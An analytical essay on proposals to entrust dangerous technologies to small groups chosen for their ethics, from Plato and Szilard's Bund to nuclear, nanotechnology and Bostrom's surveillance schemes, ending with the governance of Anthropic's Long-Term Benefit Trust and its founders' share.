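# Entrusting advanced technology to a few people chosen for their ethics: the proposals and the case against them

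## What a guardian arrangement is and why people propose one

A guardian arrangement gives final control over a technology to a small group of people who are picked for their character and judgment, not elected by the people affected. The members of this group are the guardians, and those who pick them, or write the rules for picking them, are the choosers. The idea is very old as a theory of government. In *Las armas nucleares*, a lecture on who should control nuclear weapons, the Yale political scientist Robert Dahl (1985) finds it in Plato, in Confucius a century earlier, and in Lenin's doctrine of the party as a vanguard. Since the atomic age began, people have also proposed it for single technologies. Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived the nuclear chain reaction, imagined an order of exceptional people that he called the Bund. Others later proposed or tried guardian arrangements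 for scarce medical machines and for molecular nanotechnology, the building of things atom by atom. The AI company Anthropic now has a trust that elects most of its board.

Schemes to put trustworthy people in charge can differ greatly in who chooses the guardians, what test they must pass, what powers they hold, how long they serve, and who can remove them. How much each of these matters depends on the others. A poor test of character does limited damage if the guardians serve short terms and somebody can dismiss them, but if nobody can remove them, the arrangement depends almost entirely on the test. Their powers matter too, since a board that can only block a technology's release has far less control over it than one that can order its use.

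Dahl lists three things a true guardian would need: moral understanding of the public good, instrumental knowledge of how to bring it about, and virtue, by which he means the ability and the will to pursue it. Modern proposals depend on something close to Dahl's virtue, here called ethical reliability. This is a settled disposition to act well with power over others, including when tempted, unobserved or under pressure, and a person with great technical skill, such as a brilliant weapons engineer, may have none of it.

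Plato works out his answers at length in *The Republic*, written around 375 BC. The founders of his imagined city watch candidates from childhood, test them with toil, pain, terrors and then pleasures, and reject anyone who stops believing that the city's interest comes first. Those who pass as boys, as youths and as adults become rulers and are honoured in life and after death. Because Plato wants rulers who know the good, *The Republic, Book VII* also has them study arithmetic to turn the soul towards truth and being. Guardians own only necessities, eat together like soldiers in a camp, receive fixed pay that covers only the year's expenses, and may not touch gold or silver. Plato worries that guardians with land and money of their own would become tyrants, as badly kept watchdogs turn on the sheep. He adds a "royal lie", that God mixed gold into the rulers, silver into their auxiliaries,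 and brass and iron into everyone else, and he hopes that even the rulers will believe it. He gives ordinary citizens no means of dismissing a ruler.

The standard objection is the question *quis custodiet ipsos custodes?* (who will guard the guards themselves?). It is often credited to Plato but comes from the Roman poet Juvenal's sixth Satire, though some editors suspect that someone else added the verses later. In the poem, the guards are there to keep a wife faithful, and she starts her affairs with them. Guards who are honest at first can still fail, because anyone who wants what they are guarding has a reason to corrupt them. Plato relies on the guardians' training and poverty to make them guard themselves, and his city has no other safeguard if the training fails.

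### Advice, delegation and guardianship

People often rely on experts and trusted people without placing themselves under a guardian. When a doctor recommends an operation, the doctor is giving expert advice, and the patient can refuse it. A woman going abroad who gives her brother power of attorney to sell her flat is delegating. She hands over decisions but can still review them, and she can revoke his power if she dislikes the offers he is considering. A person under guardianship in the strict sense cannot take the decisions back. Parents, for example, decide where a small child lives and whether it has an operation, and the child cannot dismiss them. Even so, parenthood is milder than political guardianship, because a court can step in against bad parents and children grow up.

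Dahl makes the same distinction. He uses "alienation of control" to mean handing over decisions with no effective power to take them back. He argues that people who accept guardians permanently alienate their authority rather than delegate it, and that their only recourse afterwards is revolution.

The word "effective" matters because a constitution can describe delegation even when citizens have lost control of the decision in practice. Foreign Policy In Focus quotes *Controlling Nuclear Weapons*, the book from which Dahl drew his lecture, where he imagines citizens who know too little even to judge the terms on which they could safely delegate. These citizens lose control of the decision although elections continue, and Dahl calls the result "a de facto regime of guardianship". He thinks the United States came to run its nuclear weapons this way, though he grants that the officials concerned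 are subject to some real political control.

One of his examples concerns the "Football", the locked case with the coded messages that a president would use to order a nuclear launch. The official responsible for it from the Johnson to the Carter administration later wrote that no new president in his time received more than one briefing on its contents, and that no president could open it. Only junior officers, aides and the head of the White House Military Office had the combination. This is one man's memoir and thin evidence about the whole system of command, but it suggests checking, in any scheme described as mere delegation, whether the person who formally holds the power to take a decision back could actually use it.

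### The argument that modern proposals share

Modern proposals disagree about who the guardians should be. They mostly get there by the same route:

1. Some technologies let a few people do vast harm.
2. Open access to those technologies is therefore unsafe.
3. States and markets have bad incentives, so neither can safely hold them.
4. Some people are much more trustworthy than others.
5. So the trustworthy should hold control.

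The Harvard scholar Elaine Scarry worries about the harm a few officials could do. In Harvard Magazine's *Nuclear weapons are incompatible with the U.S. constitution and democracy* (2014), she calls nuclear weapons "out-of-ratio" weapons because they let a very small number of people annihilate a very large number, with no possible place for the population in authorising the attack. The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen worries more about everyone else. His *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024) defines a "recipe for ruin" as a simple, inexpensive procedure that an individual or small group with typical education and resources could follow to do catastrophic damage to humanity. He knows of none today but expects that someone will find one, and sooner with the help of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field.

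Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, supports the worry with the Castle Bravo bomb test of 1954. The designers expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium was inert. He also argues that no power could have threatened human survival in 1900, but that by 1960 the great powers plausibly could have, by using a sizeable fraction of the world's resources. By 2026, he thinks, bioengineering had plausibly brought world-changing destruction within reach of much smaller actors. Castle Bravo is good evidence that first-rate scientists can miss a danger, but weaker evidence that there are undiscovered dangers that are cheap and easy to produce, since the bomb was expensive and hard to build.

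The people Nielsen calls "accels", who want AI development to speed up, reject this premise because they deny or minimise the risk of catastrophe. Nielsen does not claim to have an argument that would convert sceptics. He suspects the disagreement comes from intuitions people pick up with their training, so physicists and chemists find hidden destructive power plausible while many economists do not. He also notes, against his own view, that violence between people has fallen over the same four centuries in which technology gave individuals increasing power.

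The case against open access now rests largely on AI models. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can train the model further. Nielsen describes Evo 2, a biological model that the Arc Institute trained on roughly 128,000 genomes, leaving out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes humans. As a result, the model does very badly at generating human viruses. But the institute released the weights and the training code, and Nielsen infers that further training would almost certainly undo the precaution quickly. A group led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt tested further training on an open language model and found that a few hundred dollars' worth made it far more helpful to someone seeking pandemic agents. Participants in the experiment might have found the same information elsewhere, but more slowly.

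Advocates of open-source AI reject the argument that AI should be kept closed because it is dangerous. Nielsen accepts the danger but doubts that closure achieves much. His 2024 essay points out that GPT-3 seemed huge and very expensive in 2020, but four years later many open models were far better and some cost relatively little to train. Know-how spreads whether or not anyone publishes the weights. If that pattern holds, guardians might control the first dangerous system but not the cheaper ones that follow, which is a serious problem for any scheme meant to ensure exclusive control.

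The complaint about incentives applies to both markets and states. Markets supply safety where customers feel the harm at once and can see its cause. Nielsen notes that airline deaths per passenger fell by a factor of roughly 50 in 50 years. Markets did badly with asbestos and carbon emissions, where the harm came late or fell on third parties, and he expects much of the harm from advanced AI to be of that sort. He doesn't think a well-meaning chief executive would change this, since the companies that grow fastest will come to dominate. This is also an objection to putting guardians inside a company. States, meanwhile, built enough warheads to destroy every city of more than 100,000 people. The Loop's *The democratic cost of nuclear weapons* also describes French nuclear tests in Polynesia, where secrecy made it easier to expose thousands of civilians to radiation.

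Free-market believers reject the half about markets. The half about states is disputed by believers in public institutions, who can cite successes such as the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and the Montreal Protocol, which phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Commercial incentives also came to favor the phase-out. Du Pont, the largest maker of those chemicals, had begun looking for substitutes more than a decade before the protocol and, after some hesitation, backed the switch. Nielsen, who counts such agreements among humanity's greatest achievements, thinks AI will be harder because people do not agree on the threat.

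The argument for guardians starts from the premise that some people are more trustworthy than others, which sounds like common sense. The legal theorist N. A. Shaveko gives a scholarly version in *The democracy and substantive justice*: governing takes virtues and competences that are inevitably more developed in some people than in others, which puts the moral case for universal suffrage in doubt. Nuclear near misses give the premise some support. Nielsen credits two Soviet officers, Stanislav Petrov and Vasili Arkhipov, with each making a choice that stopped a full-scale nuclear exchange, so it plainly can matter who makes such decisions. But nobody had picked either man as a guardian of humanity. The argument also requires choosers who can identify trustworthy people beforehand, and guardians who stay trustworthy once they have power. Democratic critics, including Dahl, deny that anyone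 has found a satisfactory way to pick such people.

Nielsen accepts most of this argument but rejects its conclusion. He thinks safety will require a good deal of surveillance, which gives the watchers power over the watched, so relying on trusted authorities to run it creates "a single point of failure, and a recipe for authoritarianism". Guardians are themselves a few people with the power to do vast harm. He would rather build the protections into the technology, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA while the orders stay encrypted, though he acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to do this in general.

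Abolitionists instead reject the conclusion because they want nobody to hold the technology. Foreign Policy In Focus takes this view of nuclear weapons, and Scarry presents the choice as between getting rid of the weapons and getting rid of Congress and the citizens.

Another objection is that guardians may lack legitimacy, the right to decide for others, even if they decide well. None of the numbered premises mentions legitimacy, so a critic can accept them all and still deny that the guardians have a right to rule. The Loop argues along these lines that starting a nuclear war is probably the most consequential single decision a state can make, so it cannot be the one decision that a democracy exempts from the people's right to rule. That right may be hard to exercise if *The arsenal and the ballot box* is correct that nuclear war is too fast and destructive to be adequately controlled.

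### Why control of such a technology means deciding about life and death

Whoever controls a technology of this kind decides whom to protect, whom to put at risk, and whom to harm to prevent something worse. Plato accepts such decisions in *The Republic*, where the city's doctors leave the incurably diseased to die and its judges put to death people with incurable souls.

Even decisions about protecting people, the gentlest of these, are hard. Dahl borrows an example from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. A new strain of flu will kill 600 people unless the government acts. One programme would save 200 of them for certain. The other has a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Both would save 200 people on average, and most people choose the first. When the experimenters described the same options in terms of deaths, so that the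 first meant 400 people would certainly die, most people chose the gamble. The rewording swayed sophisticated respondents as readily as naive ones, which is a reason to doubt that guardians would be immune.

Advanced technology can endanger people without a war or even ill will. The Castle Bravo nuclear test seriously exposed more than a thousand people to radiation because its designers had the physics wrong. Harming some people to prevent worse, by contrast, is a deliberate policy. Nuclear deterrence threatens mass killing to prevent war, and someone has to choose the targets. Limiting them to military sites spares fewer civilians than one might expect. Dahl reports that in a 1962 German defence ministry war game, the players chose only military targets, but between 10 and 15 million people died in the simulation.

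Dahl's hardest case is a choice between two strategies. The first has a substantial chance of avoiding nuclear war indefinitely, but a war would kill virtually everyone in the United States. The second makes war considerably more likely, but a war would kill about a quarter of the population. If *p* is the probability of war under the first strategy and *q* is the probability under the second, the expected share of the population killed is about *p* under the first and *q*/4 under the second. The second strategy therefore kills fewer people on average whenever *q* is less than four times *p*. For example, if *p* is 10% and *q* is 30%, the expected losses are 10% and 7.5% of the population.

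But nobody knows *p* or *q*, and knowing them would not settle much. Someone who thinks losing an entire people is far more than four times as bad as losing a quarter of them will accept a higher *q* than the formula allows. Someone who mainly wants to avoid any nuclear war will choose the all-or-nothing strategy. Dahl concludes that there are no expert answers to such a choice. A guardian would still have to choose, and everyone else would have to live with a decision based on that guardian's attitude to risk.

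## Proposals for a chosen order or agency to hold nuclear and nanotechnology

Leo Szilard dated his idea for an order of guardians, the Bund (German for a league or band), to the mid-1920s, when he was a young physicist in Berlin. It was at first a plan for governing in general, and he did not think of the nuclear chain reaction until September 1933. Later proposals started with a danger, such as plutonium or a self-copying factory, and then described the people or agency that might contain it. The five questions about choosers, tests, powers, terms and removal apply to all these proposals.

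### Szilard's Bund

The historian Richard Rhodes (1986), in *Moonshine*, quotes Szilard's proposal that "if we possessed a magical spell" for recognising the best young people early, we could train them to think independently and create a "spiritual leadership class" that would renew itself. Members would get neither wealth nor personal glory, and would take on burdens to show their devotion. *Leo Szilard's Failed Quest to Build a Ruling Class*, an essay in Palladium by the entrepreneur Zachary Lerangis, describes the recruits as promising teenagers who would live under almost monastic discipline. They would keep only the money they needed to live on, and many would vow celibacy.

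Szilard was less definite about their powers. He thought the group might influence public affairs without official standing, work beside government and parliament, or replace them. At another time he wrote that the order was supposed to "represent the state". Its members would form cells of 30 to 40 people, and he expected some kind of representative democracy to develop within them.

Szilard had seen something like this succeed in physics. As a student in Berlin, he introduced himself to Einstein and talked him into giving a seminar. After only a year of university physics, he brought Einstein a proof in thermodynamics. Einstein said it was impossible, listened for five or ten minutes, and accepted it. Szilard thought political problems were rarely as deep as the scientific ones his generation had solved, so he expected the same sort of open discussion to solve them faster. He also had good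 reason to look for an alternative to parliament, because in the mid-1920s he expected German democracy to last only another generation or two. It collapsed sooner than that.

But physicists can settle an argument with a proof or an experiment, whatever they would like to be true, whereas neither can settle Dahl's choice between a strategy that makes nuclear war rarer and one that makes it less deadly. Einstein saw the weakness early, saying in 1930 that his friend Szilard "tends to overestimate the role of rational thought in human life" (Bernstein 1987, *Leo Szilard*).

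Szilard's "magical spell" is an admission that he had no test for choosing members. Yet the rest of the plan depends on one, since he expected the order's selection and education of its members to produce fair majorities at the top. Existing members would choose new ones, which leaves open who would choose the first. When Szilard tried to start the Bund in 1930, he gathered his acquaintances, most of them young physicists. The outline that Rhodes quotes gives no term of service and no way for outsiders to dismiss anyone.

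H. G. Wells influenced Szilard, but if Szilard's own dating is right, he had already thought of the Bund when he read Wells's *The Open Conspiracy* in 1928. The book is a tract on how science-minded people might build a world republic, and Szilard used the phrase "open conspiracy" on and off for the rest of his life. Wells's novel *The World Set Free* is closer to the idea of the Bund. Its scientist hero, frightened by his discovery, feels that "some secret association of wise men should take care of his work". But Szilard read the novel only in 1932, two years after he tried to found the order.

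Wells himself did not want an order. The historian Lesley Hall, in *Open Conspirators Seek Similar*, describes his conspiracy as a loose network of able people who would form temporary associations for particular tasks. Enthusiasts kept writing to ask how to join, and one announced that he was forming a "disciplined and militant group". Wells refused to lead them. He thought a single organisation would settle into an orthodoxy and stop being creative almost at once, citing Christianity and Communism as warnings. Szilard hoped that training in independent thought would prevent this. Wells's objection is harder to answer when a body picks its own successors, because members are likely to recognise the "best" in people who agree with them.

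When Szilard had a dangerous secret of his own, he gave it to a state. He applied for a patent on the chain reaction in the spring of 1934, and recalls in *Reminiscences* (1968) that he knew what publication would mean because he had read Wells. He could keep the patent secret only by assigning it to the government, so he assigned it to the British Admiralty.

Szilard returned to his idea of the Bund in 1961, in a much milder form. He asked the Ford Foundation to support a National Society of Fellows that would educate and influence high officials, but it declined. The same year he published *The Voice of the Dolphins*, a story in which dolphins at a research institute in Vienna give advice that brings about disarmament. At the end the narrator admits that the dolphins may have done nothing and that the scientists may have been guiding the world themselves. If so, the scientists ruled by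 hiding the source of their authority, as the guardians do with Plato's royal lie.

Szilard's later record is mixed evidence on whether brilliant scientists make good political guardians. Bernstein credits him with foreseeing the nuclear stalemate and the danger that missile defences would speed up the arms race. But in 1960 Szilard proposed that John F. Kennedy give $10,000 to the campaign of his rival Hubert Humphrey to make the contest fair. Bernstein thinks this shows that Szilard misjudged both Kennedy and American politics.

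### How Vannevar Bush gained control by accepting a superior

Vannevar Bush, an engineer and former vice-president of MIT, got much of what Szilard wanted because he asked for less. In 1940 he planned a wartime research agency with a few fellow administrators and won over people in the army, Congress and the White House. President Roosevelt then approved the plan in a meeting of less than ten minutes. Critics called it a grab for money and authority by a small company of scientists and engineers, and Bush agreed in his memoirs, which Palladium quotes, that this was "exactly what it was."

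Szilard had tried to reach Roosevelt too. In 1939 he wrote a letter, signed by Einstein, warning that an atomic bomb might be possible. In a supplement, he suggested a liaison between the scientists and the administration, and implicitly recommended himself. This led to a slow-moving committee and $6,000 for research. In 1941, after a British report persuaded Bush that a bomb was feasible, Bush secured approval for a vast programme in one meeting. Roosevelt kept decisions about using the weapon for himself and named five advisers, including Bush and his deputy, the chemist James Conant.

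This arrangement settled the questions that Szilard left open. The president chose Bush, gave him the job of developing weapons, and could dismiss him. This delegation was secret, and the public had no chance to review it. Bush generally left policy to the generals and statesmen, and Palladium calls his circle the "anti-Bund".

Scientists outside that circle lost influence because of the bargain. In 1945 Szilard told James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, that a group of scientists should advise the cabinet on nuclear weapons. Byrnes disliked both the proposal and Szilard, whose later petition against bombing Japan changed nothing. Palladium attributes his defeat to a lack of organisation, leverage and political skill. These reasons explain why he never built a Bund, but they don't show whether one would have governed well.

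### An international owner for dangerous atomic work

In January 1946 Byrnes himself asked for a plan to control atomic energy. He appointed a committee led by Under-Secretary of State Dean Acheson, with Bush and Conant among its members. According to Acheson's covering letter to the *Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), Byrnes expected the United Nations to take up the problem soon. Acheson turned to five consultants for the detailed work. David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, chaired the group, and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that designed the bomb, supplied much of the physics. The other three came from industry.

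Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, doubted that inspection alone could stop nations from building atomic bombs. Nuclear power and bombs require much the same mines, refineries and reactors, so if nations owned these, an inspector would have to prove that a government intended to misuse a lawful plant. They therefore proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority own or manage the dangerous activities itself, while nations and companies could carry on harmless ones under licence. Anyone else who opened a uranium mine or built a plant to make plutonium would then be in violation, and nobody would need to prove intent.

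The Acheson-Lilienthal report also argued that able scientists would not spend their careers only inspecting other people's work, and that clever cheats would outwit less able inspectors. Its proposed Authority would therefore also do research and build reactors, to attract people who knew at least as much as anyone trying to evade them. It would spread its plants around the world, so that a government that seized those on its own soil would gain no decisive lead and would alert every other country.

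This plan depends far less on good character than the Bund does. Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan to the United Nations in June 1946, wanted staff of proven competence, drawn as far as possible from many countries. Neither he nor the consultants proposed a test of virtue. They relied on ownership, geography and mixed nationality to limit what a bad official could do. The consultants left the make-up of the governing board to later negotiation, although rival governments were bound to care most about who sat on it.

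Baruch added his own demand that violators be punished swiftly, with no permanent member of the Security Council able to veto the punishment. The United States would give up its bombs only in stages, as the system of control came into force. The Soviet Union proposed the reverse order, in which states would first ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks, and it refused to give up the veto. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan then failed in the Security Council.

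Acheson and Lilienthal disliked Baruch's changes. The original report may not have had a much better chance, though some historians think it was more likely to succeed. Stalin already had a bomb programme under way, and any version required him to let an international staff own mines and plants inside the Soviet Union, at a time when most members of the United Nations tended to side with the United States. Nobody in 1946 had the trust of both sides, which anyone choosing a guardian body for the whole world would need.

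### Weinberg's custodians

By the 1970s the concern had extended from bombs to nuclear power. Alvin Weinberg, director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, wrote in *Social Institutions and Nuclear Energy* (1972) that nuclear engineers had made a "Faustian bargain" with society. They offered an almost inexhaustible source of energy from breeder reactors, which make more fuel than they burn. In return, they asked society to be much more vigilant, and to keep its institutions going much longer, than it was used to.

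How long nuclear material must be guarded depends on how quickly it decays. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so roughly a thousandth of it remains after 240,000 years. The oldest continuous institutions, such as the Catholic Church, have lasted less than a tenth of one half-life. Weinberg wanted a permanent group of highly skilled and dedicated people to run the reactors and look after the waste. He compared them to the "military priesthood" that already guarded nuclear weapons against accidental use. Borrowing from the physicist Eugene Wigner, he also pointed out that humanity had made such a commitment before when it took up farming, which, unlike hunting, requires a stable social order year after year.

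Weinberg tried to keep the burden small. He thought burying waste in salt beds would leave little to do except make sure nobody drilled into them, and he suggested concentrating reactors at a few permanent sites. He believed the bargain was worth accepting but that society had to decide, so he was not asking for power over anyone in Szilard's sense.

Later generations get no say in that decision, however. The economist Allen Kneese argued in *The Faustian Bargain* (1973) that cost-benefit analysis could not settle whether to impose such a burden on people who would receive few of the benefits. Later generations could in principle replace Weinberg's cadre, but they would still need custodians because the waste would remain.

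He said little about how to choose its members or keep them dedicated. The linguist Thomas Sebeok went further in 1984, in a report for an American nuclear waste agency on how to warn people ten thousand years in the future. He proposed an "atomic priesthood", a commission that would choose its own members and use ritual and legend to keep everyone else away from the burial sites. A false legend might work for a time, but it would be a poor safeguard if sceptical people dug to check whether it was true.

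### A nanotechnology police that must be incorruptible

In *Ethical Administration of Nanotechnology*, Chris Phoenix (2002), a writer on molecular nanotechnology, considers a technology that people might copy faster than any authority could license it. Phoenix assumes for the sake of argument a tabletop factory that builds products atom by atom, including more factories. It might weigh two pounds and copy itself in about an hour from less than a dollar's worth of methanol. If every factory copied itself hourly, one would become more than 16 million in a day.

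People could use such factories to make weapons, drugs, or surveillance devices too small to see. Phoenix also considers "gray goo", a device that turns living matter into copies of itself. He thinks nobody would build it by accident and that armies and companies would have no use for it, but he notes that some people write computer viruses for fun. He also thinks giving up the research would not help, because China, Europe and Japan had their own programmes and the benefits were too good to pass up.

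Phoenix wants a nanotechnology police to keep watch and act fast, with "broad powers to exert force on random people or property". He says it is crucial that this police be incorruptible, and he bases his plan for achieving this on the work of Jane Jacobs, the writer on cities. She divided working morality into a commercial code for traders and a guardian code for soldiers, police and officials. Her guardians need not be exceptional people, but they must follow rules such as shunning trade, obeying superiors, being loyal and keeping to tradition. Refusing to trade protects them against bribes, much as Plato's ban on gold was meant to do.

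The code gives less protection against corruption other than bribery. An officer who never takes a bribe can still want more power, or cover up a colleague's crime out of loyalty. Another of Jacobs's guardian rules is to deceive for the sake of the task. Phoenix acknowledges that this rule makes many people uncomfortable but thinks it is probably necessary. Allowing deception would make the police harder for outsiders to check.

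Phoenix himself argues that guardians cannot do the job alone. They are slow to change, and he wants them to be, because hasty guardians may create solutions that do more harm than the original problem, so the new tools they need must come from elsewhere. A ban or total control would also keep cheap goods from people who are suffering for lack of them. Many would turn to a black market, and smuggling would be impossible to stop once a small factory could make a larger one. He blames much of the Soviet Union's fall on its use of guardian ethics to run commerce and information.

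Phoenix's remedy is to make guardians share power with companies, which follow the commercial code, and with people who give away what they design, such as the programmers of the free Linux operating system. In a post for the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, he describes a design he worked out with Robert Chappell, in which each group would have its own branch of an international body. Each branch would reach its own position and then bargain with the other two. The body could inspect military programmes, monitor independent developers, certify products and enforce its rules.

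Szilard would have put ethicists and scientists in charge, but Phoenix would have them only advise, because they represent ideas while the branches represent people.

The branches would check one another, which is better than trusting the police to be incorruptible. But Phoenix does not explain how citizens would remove a branch's leaders, and the proposal allows democracy inside the branches without requiring it. It is also unclear whether the commercial and free-design branches, which shun force, could stop a guardian branch that had the weapons and the surveillance equipment. Phoenix filed the post under "bell-the-cat", after the fable in which the mice agree on a good plan that none of them can carry out, and ended it by asking whether the idea could work.

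*CRN Issues Call for Global Administration of Molecular Nanotechnology* (2003) turned the idea into a public appeal. It came from the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, where Phoenix was director of research. The Center's executive director, Mike Treder, said that creating an international administration might take twenty years and that the technology could arrive sooner. More than twenty years later, neither the administration nor the technology exists. This gives some support to critics who thought the technology was much further off, but it does not weaken Treder's point that governments would need a long time to agree.

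### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom extended the argument to technology in general. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not yet drawn one, and Bostrom sees no sign that this is due to anything but luck.

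In his main example, which begins with Szilard in 1933, Bostrom imagines that anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Among billions of people, a few would have done it whatever the penalty, and cities would have become very hard to sustain. Bostrom hypothesizes that continued technological development will at some point make this sort of devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition", in which states have a limited capacity to prevent crimes, the world has no reliable way to solve its gravest coordination problems, and people's motives vary widely. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade.

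Two remedies follow from the two missing capacities. Preventive policing would stop individuals and small groups before they acted. Global governance would stop states from striking first or from each doing a little damage that added up to a catastrophe. To show how far preventive policing might have to go, Bostrom imagines that everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. Software flags suspicious behaviour, and officers at a monitoring station decide whether to intervene. He presents this as an extreme case and does not propose building it now.

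The case for such measures is strongest if the danger is as easy to produce as in Bostrom's example. Deterrence fails against people who do not mind dying, and even if the police catch 99% of them, the rest can still destroy a city. Bostrom claims only that the hypothesis may well be true and that, if it is, surveillance and world governance have a benefit people usually overlook.

He acknowledges that surveillance on this scale could help a despot stay in power for good, and that it creates a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism" even if its builders never intend to use it that way. As a partial safeguard, he suggests requiring several independent parties to consent before the system can operate, and showing each official only the information needed for a given decision. He does not say who would appoint these parties or what would happen if they conspired. The economist Bryan Caplan had already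 argued, in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), that a world government is especially dangerous because it leaves no freer rival to outperform it or to show its subjects that life could be better.

Nielsen's objection that trusted watchers are a single point of failure applies fully to Bostrom's monitoring stations. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp object instead that arguments of this kind treat dangerous technology as almost inevitable, and so give more weight to watching everyone than to stopping the comparatively few institutions that develop it. Bostrom does favour holding back particular technologies in some cases, but he doubts that this would work as a general solution. David Manheim, in *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020), argues that growing complexity may make civilisation collapse without any black ball, in which case officers looking for bad actors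 would miss the cause.

Cremer and Kemp's reply is persuasive for technologies that need large laboratories, as the first atomic bombs did. It is less persuasive once the knowledge is public and the materials are cheap, which is the case that worries Bostrom most. But his officers would also need the most power over everyone else in that case, and he does not explain how to find people fit to hold it.

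### The five proposals compared

None of the five settles how long a guardian would serve, or gives the people affected a working way to dismiss one.

| Proposal | Who chooses? | What test? | What powers? | How long? | Who removes them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Szilard's Bund | Existing members; unanswered for the first ones | Unanswered | From informal influence to replacing parliament | Unanswered | Unanswered |
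| Atomic authority of 1946 | Governments; the make-up of the board unanswered | Competence and mixed nationality | Owning or managing dangerous mines and plants | Unanswered | Unanswered |
| Weinberg's custodians | Unanswered | Skill and dedication; how to judge dedication unanswered | Running reactors and guarding waste | As long as the waste is dangerous; unanswered for individuals | Unanswered |
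| Phoenix's nanotechnology body | States, companies and free designers; the method unanswered | A code of conduct for the police; how to test for it unanswered | Surveillance, inspection and force | Unanswered | Unanswered, though the branches check one another |
| Bostrom's policing and governance | Unanswered | Unanswered | Watching everyone and restraining states | Unanswered | Unanswered, though several parties must consent to the system's use |

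## Trustees and founders as guardians inside an AI company

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, has the most developed guardian arrangement now in force. Its guardians are five trustees with no financial stake in the company, who elect most of its board of directors, and seven of its founders, who control just over half the vote on most other shareholder matters. Planners from Szilard to Bostrom could leave the guardians' terms of service and dismissal for later, but Anthropic had to settle more of them because it listed its shares on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and had to tell investors who would control the company. The share sale raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

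These guardians control one company's models and not AI in general, so a rival can still build what they hold back.

### The trust and the directors it elects

As a Delaware public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and its stated purpose of responsibly developing and maintaining advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October before selling shares to the public. This duty lets directors forgo profit but doesn't determine who they are. Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 to choose most of them.

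The trust owns a single special share, called Class T. The share pays no dividends and generally carries no vote on ordinary shareholder business, but it lets the trustees elect and remove four of the seven directors. Trustees serve one-year terms. Existing trustees select new ones "in consultation with Anthropic", the company explained when the former California judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joined in January (Anthropic, 2026).

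The prospectus provides for five trustees, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. By the time of the listing they were Cuéllar; the global health leader Neil "Buddy" Shah, who chairs the trust; the national security expert Richard Fontaine; the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke; and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. Stubbs joined only on 21 October, CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* reports. Three of the five joined in 2026, the year two founding trustees left.

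The trustees elected Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, former White House official Chris Liddell, and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. When Narasimhan joined the board in April 2026, Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the trust now made up a majority. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, answered "Kinda" to the question of whether the trust really elects a majority.

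His caution soon looked justified. Jay Kreps, another director the trust had appointed, resigned in May, and his seat was still empty on 7 October, according to loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong. That left three trust-appointed directors on a board of six. Under the company's charter at the time, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. So for more than four months, the trust's directors could not outvote the other three on their own. The trustees could have ended this by filling the seat, so the fault lay more in how they used the rules than in the rules themselves.

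The trust cannot directly dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, and it does not run the company from day to day. It has to work through the directors. A board can normally replace a chief executive, but directors owe their duties to the company and may disagree with the trustees who elected them. The trustees can then remove those directors and elect others.

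The rule against financial interests applies to trustees but not to the directors they elect. Hastings, for example, has 9,410 shares as restricted stock units, worth about $780,000 at the offer price of $83. A charitable fund he set up also expressed interest in buying up to $300 million of stock, according to a second Financial Express article. Neither fact proves bad judgment, and Hastings was already very rich, but he and the other directors would vote on whether to delay a profitable product.

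### The founders' share

The founders exercise their power through Founder LLC, which holds the only Class F share. Its members are Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei (who is president and chairs the board), Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Each has one vote on how to use the share. It carries 50.1% of the voting power on general shareholder matters, including the election of the three directors the trust does not choose.

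| Class | Main holders | Voting power | Share in profits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and other shareholders | One vote per share, 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| N | Strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |
| T | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| F | Founder LLC | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
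| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

Issuing more shares does not dilute the founders' vote, because the votes of the single Class F share grow with those of the Class A shares. The Class F share has about 1,004 votes for every 1,000 that Class A shareholders have. The founders also own Class A shares, which give each of them about 1.6% of the total vote. If all seven vote together, they have roughly 61%.

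Any four of the seven can direct the Class F share, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* notes, so four people can decide a general shareholder vote. Protos also notes that Benjamin Mann, who is often called a co-founder and has worked at Anthropic since January 2021, is not one of the seven.

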